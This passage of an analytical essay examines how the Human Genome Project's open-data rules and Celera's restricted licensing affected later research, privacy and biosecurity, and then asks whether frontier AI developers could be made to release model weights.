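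Researchers who wanted to use Celera's data commercially had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies also paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the full database. Universities paid far less, but Times Higher Education reported that they had to sign up at least ten named users for three years at $15,000 per user per year, a minimum of $450,000 in total. At its peak, the service had about 25 companies and 200 academic institutions as subscribers (Pollack, 2005, *Celera to Quit Selling Genome Information*).

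These customers knew that the HGP would release the same genes by 2003. Venter said three drug companies that had signed up "didn't want to wait for it."

### What Williams measured

Williams counted a gene as Celera's if Celera had been the first to sequence all of the gene's known RNA copies. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 met this test. The HGP sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003.

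For each gene, Williams looked up later research in a catalogue of links between genes and human traits, mostly diseases. She recorded how many papers the catalogue cited between 2001 and 2009, whether it listed any link, and whether it classed a link as well established. She then checked a directory of laboratories for any that offered a diagnostic test using the gene by 2009. For the gene RAX2, for example, the catalogue cited one paper, from 2004, which linked the gene to a common cause of sight loss in older people. Several laboratories offered a test for that link.

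The tests that laboratories sell are a useful check on the paper counts. Company scientists publish less than academics, so a fall in papers could simply mean that more of the work had moved into companies. Test counts should avoid this problem, because a laboratory has no reason to hide a test it sells.

### Celera's genes against others from 2001

The simplest comparison sets Celera's genes against the 2,851 others that first became available in 2001. The table's last three columns give the shortfall for Celera's genes as a percentage of the average for all genes, calculated from Williams's estimates.

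| Outcome | Celera's genes | Other genes from 2001 | Raw shortfall | Adjusted for earlier papers | Also adjusted for location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 40% | 15% | 12% |
| Any reported link to a trait | 40% | 56% | 36% | 35% | 28% |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 33% | 21% | 17% |
| Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% | 38% | 23% | 22% |

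The raw shortfall is misleading because Celera's genes were less promising to begin with. Some HGP laboratories had targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, and Celera mainly beat the HGP to genes that nobody had prioritized. Williams confirmed this by counting papers published about each gene from 1970 to 2000, before most of the sequencing. Celera's genes had fewer papers, even when compared only with other genes sequenced in 2001.

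Williams therefore adjusted for the number of earlier papers on each gene, and then for the gene's position in the genome, since researchers may have favoured chromosomes rich in genes. The shortfall in papers fell by more than half, while the shortfall in reported links barely changed until she adjusted for location. Her 20–30% figure is a rough summary of these adjusted results, which range from 12% to 35%.

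Williams also calculates that, without Celera's terms, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more diagnostic tests. Those figures use the raw shortfall, so they are probably too high. With the adjustment for earlier papers, the same calculation gives about 550 more papers and 24 more tests.

### The same gene before and after

Earlier papers are an imperfect guide to how promising a gene is. Williams's next approach avoids the problem by comparing each gene with itself, using an equation of this form:

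outcome = gene effect + year effect + β × restricted

"Restricted" is 1 in years when only Celera had the gene and 0 otherwise. The gene effect accounts for a gene's permanent traits, including how much it interests medical researchers, and the year effect accounts for changes common to all genes, such as a rise in research funding. β then measures the change associated with Celera's terms.

Under those terms, a gene had 0.11 fewer papers a year, a difference equal to 45% of the average. It was also 8.3 percentage points less likely to have a reported link to a trait, a difference equal to 22% of the average. The number of papers rose in the first year after a gene became free and stayed up. If researchers had simply been holding back finished papers until the restrictions ended, the number would probably have jumped and then declined.

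Timing is the weakness here because research on a newly sequenced gene may increase after a year or two whatever the terms of access, and some of that increase could look like an effect of release.

### Genes freed in 2002 and in 2003

Comparing Celera's genes only with one another addresses both problems. All 1,682 genes appeared in the same 2001 draft, and the number of earlier papers on a gene did not predict whether the HGP would sequence it in 2002 or 2003. The genes sequenced in 2002 and those sequenced in 2003 also had similar amounts of research in 2001. The main known difference is that the 2003 group spent an extra year under Celera's terms.

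The number of papers rose in 2002 for the first group and in 2003 for the second, after which the two groups had similar numbers each year. But the second group remained behind in reported links to traits for most of the decade, and its level in any given year was statistically indistinguishable from the first group's level a year earlier. The extra year of restriction seems to have delayed the accumulation of knowledge about the second group by about a year, and researchers never made up the delay.

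This is the cleanest of the comparisons, but the numbers are small. The gap in reported links was statistically significant at the 5% level only in 2007 and 2008. The lag was not statistically distinguishable from one year, but that does not prove it was exactly a year. NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* (2011) suggests that the gap might last because knowing something about a gene makes the next discovery about it easier, so scientists keep returning to the genes they already know.

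The finding also has some outside support. Williams cites work by Fiona Murray and colleagues on genetically engineered mice that the chemical company DuPont controlled. After DuPont's restrictions ended, citations to papers on those mice rose by 20 to 40% relative to papers on other mice.

### Why free viewing was not enough

The terms had a surprisingly large effect, given that academics could read the data for free. The way companies negotiate licences may partly explain this. A company that develops a test before asking for a licence has already spent its money, so Celera could demand a large share of the profit. Agreeing on a price beforehand would avoid this, but Celera could not easily tell what a test would cost to develop. The company would also have to describe its idea to Celera, which was developing its own gene-based products. An earlier study that Williams cites found that companies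 in chemicals and pharmaceuticals agreed only 23% of licences in advance.

Academics had other worries. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether the ban on redistribution stopped her from sharing data with her own graduate students. Many academics in the biotechnology boom also hoped to commercialise their work, which made it awkward to promise "non-commercial use". These explanations are plausible, but they rest on economic theory and informal conversations, so they are less certain than the estimate itself.

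### What the estimate leaves out

Some of the missing research may have gone elsewhere. If a laboratory avoided one of Celera's genes and studied a free one instead, Williams's method counts a loss even though the total amount of research stayed the same. The harm to science would then be that researchers worked on their second choice. Surveys of biomedical scientists suggest that some switch projects when they cannot get data or materials.

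The total loss was also small, because the HGP had already released most genes. The 550 or so missing papers were about 1% of those the catalogue linked to all human genes in those years. If Congress had stopped funding the HGP in 1998, Celera's terms could have covered far more genes for much longer. Williams's study therefore gives some support to Collins's case for continuing the project, though its estimate cannot simply be scaled up to a genome with no public version.

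However, Williams counts research gene by gene, so the figures would not show harm to researchers who needed the whole genome at once, such as those in bioinformatics. Ewan Birney of the European Bioinformatics Institute called the deal between Celera and *Science* "bad for bioinformatics, but palatable for single gene biology" (Smaglik 2000).

Williams also does not count any benefit from Celera's entry into the race. If the company brought the draft forward, research on all genes may have started earlier, and that could outweigh a 20–30% loss on 6% of them. Williams's narrower argument is that, once Celera had sequenced these genes, society might have done better to pay the company a lump sum and release the sequences at once. Celera's revenue peaked at $121 million in the year to June 2002, so replacing two years of revenue at that rate would have cost about $240 million, or 8% of the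 HGP's planned budget. The company would probably have asked for more, since in 2001 it still hoped for valuable patents and a lasting database business.

### Patents had less effect than contracts

Celera's restrictions came from contracts that users accepted before they saw the data. The company also had patent applications pending on many genes. Most of the applications failed, but researchers could not have known that in 2001, so fear of patents may explain part of what Williams found.

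*How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) matched the gene sequences in US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Two methods indicated that gene patents themselves had, on average, no important effect on this later work. Patented genes had attracted more interest than other genes even before they were patented, so simply comparing the two groups would give a biased result. The first method instead compared genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. The second used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, which makes the outcome of an application partly a matter of luck.

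Surveys give a more mixed picture. *Continental drift*, an article on genetic testing in Europe, cites a 2001 survey in which 53% of US laboratories had decided against developing or performing a test because of a patent. It also cites studies that found patents rarely hindered researchers. These results can all be true, because a patent holder may stop most laboratories from offering a test but still offer it. Patients then have less choice and perhaps pay more, while the number of genes with a test stays the same. An average can also hide serious harm from patents on a few important genes.

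The contrast with Celera's contracts is probably due to access. A patent makes the sequence public, and academics can often study a patented gene without asking permission. Celera's users had to sign an agreement before they could see the data. If this is right, the Bermuda Principles helped later research more by making data available than by blocking patents, even though preventing them had been a large part of the argument for the principles.

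### Drug development

Williams measured outcomes only as far as diagnostic tests, which laboratories can develop within months of a discovery. Drugs take much longer, but they depend on the same kind of knowledge. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a drug is 2.6 times as likely to succeed if genetic evidence supports the way it is meant to work. The advantage is larger when researchers are more confident that they have identified the right gene. A delay in linking genes to diseases could therefore delay drugs, although nobody seems to have identified a drug that Celera's terms delayed.

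Drug companies also invest when the underlying data is free to their competitors. In *Charted Territory*, Kao (2023) studied large public projects that mapped genetic changes in cancers and found that the maps increased private investment in clinical trials by 66%. The increase was largest among companies that had already tested drugs for related diseases. This fits the reasoning of the drug companies that paid for public gene data in the 1990s. But Kao measured the effect of having a public map, and a private map that companies could buy might also have led to more trials.

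### Openness and speed

None of these studies compares daily release with a slower public schedule. Williams compared free data with restricted data that academics could already see, so her result is about rights latency. Daily posting, the best-known feature of the Bermuda Principles, was also meant to shorten knowledge latency.

Some indirect evidence suggests that faster access to data was valuable. Drug companies paid Celera millions of dollars a year for data they could have had free by 2003, although the price also covered software and other data. If a year of restriction set later research back by about a year, shorter delays may also have set it back by roughly their own length. Replacing the old six-month rule with daily release would then have brought forward later research on each stretch of sequence by about six months.

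By the same reckoning, daily release made data available only a few days sooner than weekly release. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* reports that when the HGP's leaders complained about Celera's plan for quarterly release, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never". He was probably right about research output, and trust in the large centres was a better argument for daily release.

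## What open data did to safety

The HGP released sequence quickly and without restrictions, which helped later research but gave up control over what people did with the data. That could cause harm in three ways. Unfinished sequence might contain errors that misled its users. The DNA came from particular people, and someone might identify them or learn things they had not chosen to disclose. Once scientists released the genomes of dangerous microbes in the same way, someone might use one to cause disease on purpose. There is good evidence on privacy, but much less on errors or misuse.

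### Errors in unfinished data

Critics of daily release warned in 1996 that unchecked sequence would mislead people, but nobody seems to have counted how often it did. The damage was probably small, because the data carried warning labels and biologists had worked with rough sequence before. Still, a researcher who lost a month to a wrongly assembled contig had little reason to publish that, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that unchecked sequence did little harm.

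Supporters of openness argued that it made data more accurate. Maxson Jones and colleagues list quality control among the practical reasons for daily sharing, first in the worm laboratories and then in the HGP. The National Research Council's *Seeking Security* (2004), a US National Academies report on access to genome databases, says one benefit of open access is that all scientists can scrutinise and verify results.

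This is plausible, but the best-documented checks on the HGP's accuracy were those that centres ran on each other. The plan for the international round relied on raw readings that nobody had to post. A better example of open inspection is the dispute in PNAS, where both sides could test their claims on the public sequence of chromosome 22.

Laboratories use the HGP's sequence as a reference when they interpret a new genome, and scientists have kept correcting it in new editions since 2003. Undark's 2024 investigation, *Haunting the Human Genome Project*, reports that a newer sequence from different DNA is more accurate and complete. But an NHGRI scientist estimated that researchers would need three to five years to switch, because so many tools depend on the old one. Open data gives everyone a correction at once, but it also encourages people to build on a single version, which then becomes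 hard to replace.

### The man who supplied most of the genome

Twenty volunteers gave blood for the HGP in the spring of 1997 at the Roswell Park Cancer Institute in Buffalo, New York, after the local newspaper ran an advertisement. The institute kept no record linking names to samples. As further protection, the HGP planned to build the published genome from many people's DNA, and the consent form told volunteers that researchers expected no more than 10% of the sequence to come from any one of them.

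Just over 74% of the 2001 draft sequence came from one anonymous man, whom researchers call RP11. His DNA had gone into the first of the new clone libraries, sets of bacteria that together carry a person's whole genome in fragments. The library was very good, and by September 1998 the HGP's leaders were moving towards taking 60 to 90% of the sequence from it. Collins saw that this conflicted with the consent form. He wrote to colleagues that the form's word "expect" did not strictly forbid it, "but how far can we push this?"

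The following month, Roswell Park's ethics board voted unanimously against trying to find the ten male volunteers and ask for their consent again. It reasoned that an expectation was not a guarantee, that contacting the men could endanger RP11's anonymity, and that delay would be unethical because so many patients stood to benefit. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who reviewed the documents for Undark, found none of this convincing and noted that the 10% figure was a substantial part of the case for confidentiality. The argument about delay seems especially weak, since there were only ten people to ask. Most of the genome was still unfinished, so the HGP could have limited how much of one man's DNA it put online.

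The people involved disagree about whether the race was to blame for the broken assurance. Waterston says that Celera left no time to wait for a second library, and Pieter de Jong, whose laboratory made the first, agrees. Patrinos recalls, "We were panicking." Collins says that Celera was not the driving factor, and that combining DNA from ten people would have caused more assembly errors. De Jong's records show that his second library was still unfinished in September 1998, when the HGP brought its deadline forward, so the race probably contributed. Daily release did not cause the breach, but nobody could undo it once the sequence was public.

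RP11 has probably suffered little concrete harm. US law now bars employers and health insurers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information. To identify him, someone would generally need a matching sample of his DNA, and with that sample, 7% of his genome would identify him as well as 70%. But scientists can learn more from a sequence than a donor might expect. In 2010 researchers inferred from the public data that he had mixed African and European ancestry. The HGP's leaders never told him about his role, and Roswell Park says it no longer has the consent forms, so it may now be impossible to ask his opinion.

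### Finding one person in pooled data

Later projects collected DNA from far more people. A genome-wide association study compares hundreds of thousands of SNPs (single-letter differences) between people with a disease and people without it. Researchers often published summary figures, such as how common each letter was in each group, partly because they assumed that group averages would not reveal who had taken part. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that this assumption was wrong.

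Their method needs a person's own SNP data, the averages for the pool, and the averages for a reference population of similar ancestry. For each SNP, it calculates:

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

Y is the frequency of one letter in the person, which can only be 0, 0.5 or 1 because people carry two copies of most of their DNA. P is that letter's frequency in the reference population and M its frequency in the pool. D is positive if the person is closer to the pool than to the reference. Since people's own DNA shifts the pool slightly towards them, D should average more than zero for someone who is in it. The test then combines all the SNPs, where s is their number and SD is the standard deviation of D:

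T = mean(D) × √s / SD(D)

A rough example shows why this works. Suppose that at one SNP, half of all copies in the population carry a certain letter, and a person with two copies of that letter joins a pool of 1,000 people. The letter's expected frequency in the pool rises from 0.5 to 0.5005. Chance differences between pools of this size are typically about 0.011, more than 20 times larger, so one SNP is almost no evidence that the person is in the pool. But averaging over 50,000 such SNPs, if they vary independently, divides the chance variation by about 224, which makes the person's effect about ten times as large as the remaining noise.

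Homer and colleagues tested the method on eight mixtures of DNA from known people. In the mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified every contributor with no false positives, including some who supplied only about 0.1% of the DNA. In the two-person mixtures, close relatives of a contributor also tested positive, so the method could reveal something about people who had never joined a study.

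The discovery mattered because knowing that someone was in a study's disease group reveals that they have the disease. But an intruder would already need detailed genetic data on that person from another source. In 2008 the NIH thought it unlikely that anyone would get such data outside research, which is much less plausible now that so many people have had their DNA read.

### The NIH's withdrawal of public data

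The NIH removed the pooled statistics from the public part of its databases on 25 August 2008, according to an NIH background document (2008). *PLoS Genetics* published the paper four days later. The new policy, in NIH's *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008), covered both future studies and those already online. The agency acknowledged that similar data was available in journal articles, scientific presentations and other institutions' databases. It had no way to retrieve the copies that people had made.

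The NIH planned to offer the withdrawn statistics through controlled access, which it already used for data on individuals. A researcher at a scientific institution submits a request, and a committee of agency staff decides whether to grant it. This lets the agency know who has the data and refuse some applicants, but it slows research. In American Scientist's *DNA Research Commons Scaled Back*, a privacy specialist at Vanderbilt University said the change would hinder ordinary bioinformatics researchers looking for correlations. The article suggested that slower disease research might be a greater risk than the very small chance of identifying someone.

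The NIH eventually reached a similar view. It kept two tiers of access in its broader data-sharing policy of 2014, after researchers had shown that they could identify people in another large public dataset (The Scientist's *NIH Issues Genomic Data Sharing Rules* gives the background). But in November 2018 it restored unrestricted access to summary results from most of the studies it supports (University of Miami, *NIH Updates Management of Genomic Summary Results Under GDS Policy*, 2018). The NIH's *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (2018) explained that open summaries had great potential benefits and posed little risk to privacy. The agency kept limits for studies with particular privacy concerns, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatising traits.

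Homer's statistics were as valid in 2018 as in 2008, so the NIH seems to have changed its mind about how much the risk mattered. Ten years of restrictions had probably delayed some research, but the agency could lift them when it chose. It could not have undone an open release if the risk had turned out to be serious.

People had also raised the general privacy concern before the NIH hurriedly withdrew the data. Chicago-Kent College of Law's *NIH Pulls Genetic Information from Internet* (2008) notes that studies published several years earlier had shown that researchers could identify people from less and less genetic information. Civil liberties and patients' groups had also objected that the NIH was sharing data without specific consent. Homer and colleagues then supplied a method that worked on averages.

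### Pathogen genomes

The Bermuda Principles contained no exception for hazardous sequences. They came to cover only human DNA and standard laboratory organisms, such as yeast, the fruit fly and the mouse, so the HGP's leaders never had to decide under the principles whether to publish the genome of a dangerous microbe.

Other scientists did publish such genomes, and by 2004 those of more than 100 disease-causing microbes were freely available online, including smallpox and plague. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, US agencies, including the NIH and the Central Intelligence Agency, paid the National Academies for advice on whether this should continue. The National Research Council recommended no change, for three main reasons:

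- Open data speeds up work on vaccines and treatments, as it had during the SARS outbreak of 2003.
- Restrictions would not work, because genome files are small and easy to copy, and users whom the United States turned away could go to databases in other countries.
- A sequence is dangerous only to someone with both harmful aims and considerable skill. Data on harmless organisms could also help such a person, so there was no clear category to restrict.

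The committee also considered opening the databases to anyone who registered with a name, address and institution. Many participants at its workshop at first thought this a reasonable compromise. The committee rejected it because registration would not stop a determined attacker, companies feared that rivals would learn what they were working on, and many copies of the data already existed elsewhere. It did recommend that scientists and security experts regularly review new developments, in case these later justified restrictions.

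The sponsors had asked for working biologists' perspective and expected security officials to add their own knowledge, so the advice is not a full threat assessment. Its practical argument was strong for data that was already public. Its argument about skill was more fragile because it depended on the tools people had in 2004.

The COVID-19 pandemic later illustrated the benefits of open data. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus openly on 10 January 2020. According to *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher, Moderna and BioNTech were already using early data on the virus to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Nobody can say exactly how much time open release saved, since the companies might have obtained the sequence privately. But thousands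 of other groups also needed the sequence for testing and for tracking the virus, and no one could have listed them all in advance.

### AI models trained on public sequence

Public DNA sequences are now also used to train AI models. Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute developed with the chipmaker NVIDIA and several universities, was trained to predict the next letter in DNA instead of text, using 9.3 trillion letters from more than 128,000 genomes. In tests on BRCA1, another breast cancer gene, it distinguished harmful from harmless mutations with over 90% accuracy, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). The developers released the weights, code and training data, but excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms from that data.

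The omission made the model worse at the tasks that worried its developers. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 2026 paper on governing such models, cites Evo 2's weaker predictions about human viruses as evidence that a model's abilities depend on its training data. It is much less certain that leaving data out protects a model whose weights are public. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) concludes that current filtering may not be enough on its own.

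Developers can remove data from a training set but not from the internet. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that other people, who may not follow the same safeguards, can train the models further on data that is still online. Developers also have no agreed guidance on which data is risky. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University told Axios that some voluntarily leave out viral data based on their "best guess".

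Developers of biological models have made different guesses about the risk of training on viral data. The paper *Protein Set Transformer* lists two model families whose developers filtered out viral data and one online service that refuses certain viral queries. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models trained on data that includes human pathogens, and argues that they pose less risk because they analyse sequences instead of generating new ones. Caution also hinders medicine, since *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* attributes the limited use of such models in virology partly to biosafety concerns.

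### Restrictions on new data

The privacy and AI hazards both came from techniques that did not exist when the HGP's leaders met in Bermuda in 1996. Homer's method appeared 12 years later, and Evo 2 appeared 29 years later. Safety reviewers in 1996 might have identified privacy as a general concern, but they could hardly have predicted which files would become risky or when. By the time anyone knew, the files were on too many computers for anyone to recall them under a new rule.

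Recent proposals therefore concentrate on data that does not exist yet. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) made the case for this approach in *Science*, after more than 100 researchers called for action to prevent harmful uses of biological AI. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Controls then increase with risk, starting with managed access, followed by identity checks, approval of each use and, at the top level, advance screening.

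For the two highest levels, the proposal relies on trusted research environments, where researchers send their code to the data and take away only checked results. Health researchers in England already analyse medical records this way, but nobody has shown that it works for large AI training runs, and it would be expensive. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiered access to the models instead of the data. The two could work together, though controls on a model do little once its weights are public.

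Bloomfield and colleagues propose a scheme to avoid the faults of the NIH's controlled access. NIH committees can take months to decide, some of their decisions seem arbitrary to scientists, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Their scheme would have deadlines, a right of appeal and an independent board to write the rules. Unlike the Bermuda Principles, it would also cover all scientists. Private laboratories are currently a large gap. They need not deposit their data in national repositories and are responsible for its security themselves, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025).

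The scheme has two weaknesses. Its levels are based on the assumption that a model needs specialised data to gain the most worrying abilities. If models can learn enough from ordinary sequence data, much of which is already public, restricting new data will achieve less. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would then have to revise the levels. The scheme also needs other countries to adopt similar rules, which the National Research Council thought unlikely in 2004. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the HGP as evidence that countries can agree on how to share data, but its members agreed on a duty to release data, which is easier to monitor than a restriction.

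The COVID-19 commentary raises another problem, because even a plain genome sequence of a new human virus would fall into the lowest restricted level. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a significant outbreak, but in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the COVID-19 outbreak would be, and an expert panel might not yet have met. Governments could reduce the delay by automatically lifting restrictions for any newly discovered human virus and letting the panel reimpose them later. Scientists could then respond as quickly as they did in 2020, but the panel could restrict only data that nobody had released before it met.

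## Who would agree to release model weights

The HGP's centres kept releasing data while a company raced them. The reasons they could do so suggest an argument that might carry over to AI:

1. Someone controls a thing that every contestant needs, and can make release its price.
2. The producers can live without selling what they release.
3. Others can see whether the producers complied.
4. Release does little harm, and people can correct mistakes afterwards.

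Conclusion: a duty to release can hold in a race.

Even the genome case met the first premise only in part. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust could require data release as a condition of their grants, but Celera was funded by investors and never had to accept those terms. The HGP's centres kept to the requirement because the funders were willing to keep paying for data that a competitor could use. An agreement on model weights would be harder, because nearly all the leading AI developers are companies in Celera's position. Even if publishing weights were harmless, the other three premises would still be doubtful.

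### Who could demand release

Governments are the obvious candidates because they can pass laws and withhold contracts or permits, but in 2026 the American and Chinese governments mostly considered how to hold models back. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank FDD, reports that the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's latest products in early June because of their hacking abilities and later removed them. The legal affairs site Lawfare reports that the United States had never before applied such controls to a model, only to the chips used to train models. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that any business could run it on its own hardware.

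In July, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

The US government has a strong reason not to demand release. Its controls on chip exports have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes. If it made those companies publish their weights, Chinese developers would get models trained on chips they are not allowed to buy. China gains from open release while its companies are behind, but would have less reason to favour it if they took the lead.

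Chip and cloud suppliers also control something every developer needs. Nvidia could in principle sell chips only to companies that publish their weights, but it would turn away some of its best customers. The condition would probably have less effect on Google, which designs its own chips, and on Chinese developers, who have had to find substitutes for the best American ones. The large cloud companies are even less likely to require open weights, since several develop closed models or have invested in companies that do.

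Some buyers want open weights because a foreign government cannot cut off a model that runs on the buyer's own machines. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, two days after the American export controls. But a buyer like this can download an open model and doesn't need to bargain with OpenAI. A very large customer that insisted on a closed model could ask for a private copy of the weights, which would protect its supply without making the weights public.

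Public computing programmes are the closest equivalent to the genome funders. Chinese cities compete to reward AI developers, and another Lawfare article cites Beijing's 2026 vouchers for computing time as an example. A city could make release a condition of such a voucher, much as the NIH did with its grants. But a voucher covers only part of a company's costs, whereas an NIH grant paid for most of a sequencing centre's work. The developers with the strongest models can usually pay for their own computing, so the condition would apply mainly to weaker developers.

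Nobody now has the power to require open release in frontier AI that the NIH and the Wellcome Trust had in genome sequencing. The two governments might have it if they acted together, and they do cooperate on some AI risks. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, but that is a long way from a joint rule on what their companies must make public.

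### What a company would give up

A sequencing centre had no sales to lose by posting its data. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models. If they published the weights, any cloud company could sell the same access, and competition would push the price towards the cost of running the models.

The more a developer would lose by releasing its weights, the more a sponsor would have to pay it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company expects to earn 100 over a model's lifetime if it keeps the model closed, but only 20, from hosting and support, if it publishes the weights at launch. It would want at least 80 in compensation. A genome centre, which could not have sold its sequence, would have wanted little beyond the cost of the work.

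Nick Bostrom's philosophy paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes several ways to profit from research that others can copy. Copying takes time, so the company that did the research has a short monopoly. Doing research also keeps a company's staff skilled enough to use other people's discoveries, and researchers prefer employers who let them publish. A company may also own something that becomes more valuable when the research is free, as when a software firm gives away a program and charges for technical support.

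Bostrom distinguishes between one developer choosing to be more open and a rule that pushes all developers towards openness. One developer's openness probably speeds up progress, because the others keep their incentive to invest. A general rule, such as a duty to release weights, might slow progress because it reduces what any company can earn from a new idea, though it also saves duplicated work. Bostrom is also more confident about the benefits of open theoretical research than about the benefits of giving away a product that competes directly with commercial ones. Frontier model weights are that kind of product, so his more favourable conclusions about openness offer little support for a duty to publish them.

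### Why some companies release anyway

Many Chinese developers voluntarily publish their strongest announced models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, gives several reasons. The attention DeepSeek won with its open model in January 2025 showed other start-ups that releasing a model could attract investors and staff. Developers who adopt Alibaba's free Qwen models may later buy its cloud services. Chinese companies are also short of advanced chips and struggle to serve customers while training their next models, so it helps if users run the models on their own machines.

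The shortage dates from October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of the most powerful chips (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek*). *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) adds that open models give Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their products for. These are good reasons for a company that is behind and short of chips to release its weights, but they would be much weaker if it had plenty of chips and the best model in the world.

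Nvidia is the nearest equivalent to Merck, which paid for public gene fragments because it expected to make money from drugs. Nvidia makes money from chips, and cheap models that anyone can run give more people a reason to buy chips. On 24 July 2026 it hosted an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which compares open weights to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. Nvidia has also invested in Reflection AI, an American open-weight laboratory that raised $2 billion in 2025, according to the industry review State of AI.

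But Merck's contract specified what Waterston's laboratory had to release and when, while an investor in an AI company usually wants it to make a profit and may accept a change of policy. Meta, Microsoft, IBM and more than 20 other companies joined Nvidia in a letter opposing a ban on open weights, and OpenAI signed a few days later, although it keeps its best models closed. The letter does not commit anyone to publishing a model either. OpenAI had published two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since GPT-2, with reasoning ability close to that of its o4-mini.

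These companies release weights when doing so helps the rest of their business, and they can stop when it no longer does. Bostrom writes that a reversible policy of openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment". OpenAI's history supports him. When he wrote, he could still describe openness as part of its brand identity, and most leading developers published a great deal of their research.

### How far open models trail closed ones

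A developer gives up less by releasing a model as free alternatives catch up with it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, estimated how long open models take to match closed ones at breaking into computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open models with closed ones on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. The longer test in the table is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

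| Test | Open model | Closed model it resembled | Gap in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline figure for the gap between open and closed models is four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. DeepSeek's result on the network attack falls outside that range, so the figure describes the best open model available. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it made no special effort to get the most out of the open models. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in capability AISI had seen. The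 July figures do not show how quickly open models will match them.

The gap may differ for other skills. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* earlier estimated a general gap of four to eight months, based on outside data. Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place from Claude Fable 5 on one closely watched coding leaderboard within a day of being announced in July 2026.

The open models were also cheaper. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. So a closed model that is six months old may already have a freely available rival of similar ability that costs less than half as much per task.

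The leaders would therefore lose less if they had to release weights after a delay rather than at launch. Suppose the company in the earlier example earns 70 of its 100 in the first six months. If it then published the weights and kept a fifth of the remaining 30, it would earn 76 in total and need 24 in compensation instead of 80. A one-year delay would cost it even less.

But Webster points out that American AI companies keep even their trailing models closed, which suggests that the downside of releasing them is not negligible. The companies may worry about safety, or about showing competitors how they build their models. Some customers also keep paying for an old model because their software depends on it.

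### The dispute over distillation

Open models may trail closed ones by only a few months partly because their developers learn from the closed models. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer needs only ordinary access to the stronger model, not its weights.

American critics have accused Moonshot of building Kimi on stolen material. The July letter rejected that charge, as the think tank CEPA reports. It defined distillation as using one model's outputs "to help train or improve another" and distinguished this from unlawful misappropriation, for which it proposed narrow legal and commercial remedies. CEPA adds that every major laboratory uses the technique. Others want the US government to respond with sanctions, trade blacklists and criminal prosecutions. Many of the letter's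 signatories profit from open models, and the closed developers have an equally clear interest in stopping competitors from copying their models. Nobody has shown publicly how much of the open models' progress comes from distillation.

In the genome race, the company took data from the public project. In AI, closed developers complain that open ones are taking from them through distillation, and they are unlikely to accept a duty to release weights while they think competitors already get too much for free. Publishing weights would also make distillation easier, because developers could no longer limit the number of questions or close an account.

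Distillation makes secret weights less valuable to their owner if competitors can reproduce much of a model's ability by training their own models on its outputs. A company that believed this might more readily accept a requirement to release its weights after a delay, but it might also stop selling access to its best model.

### What outsiders can see

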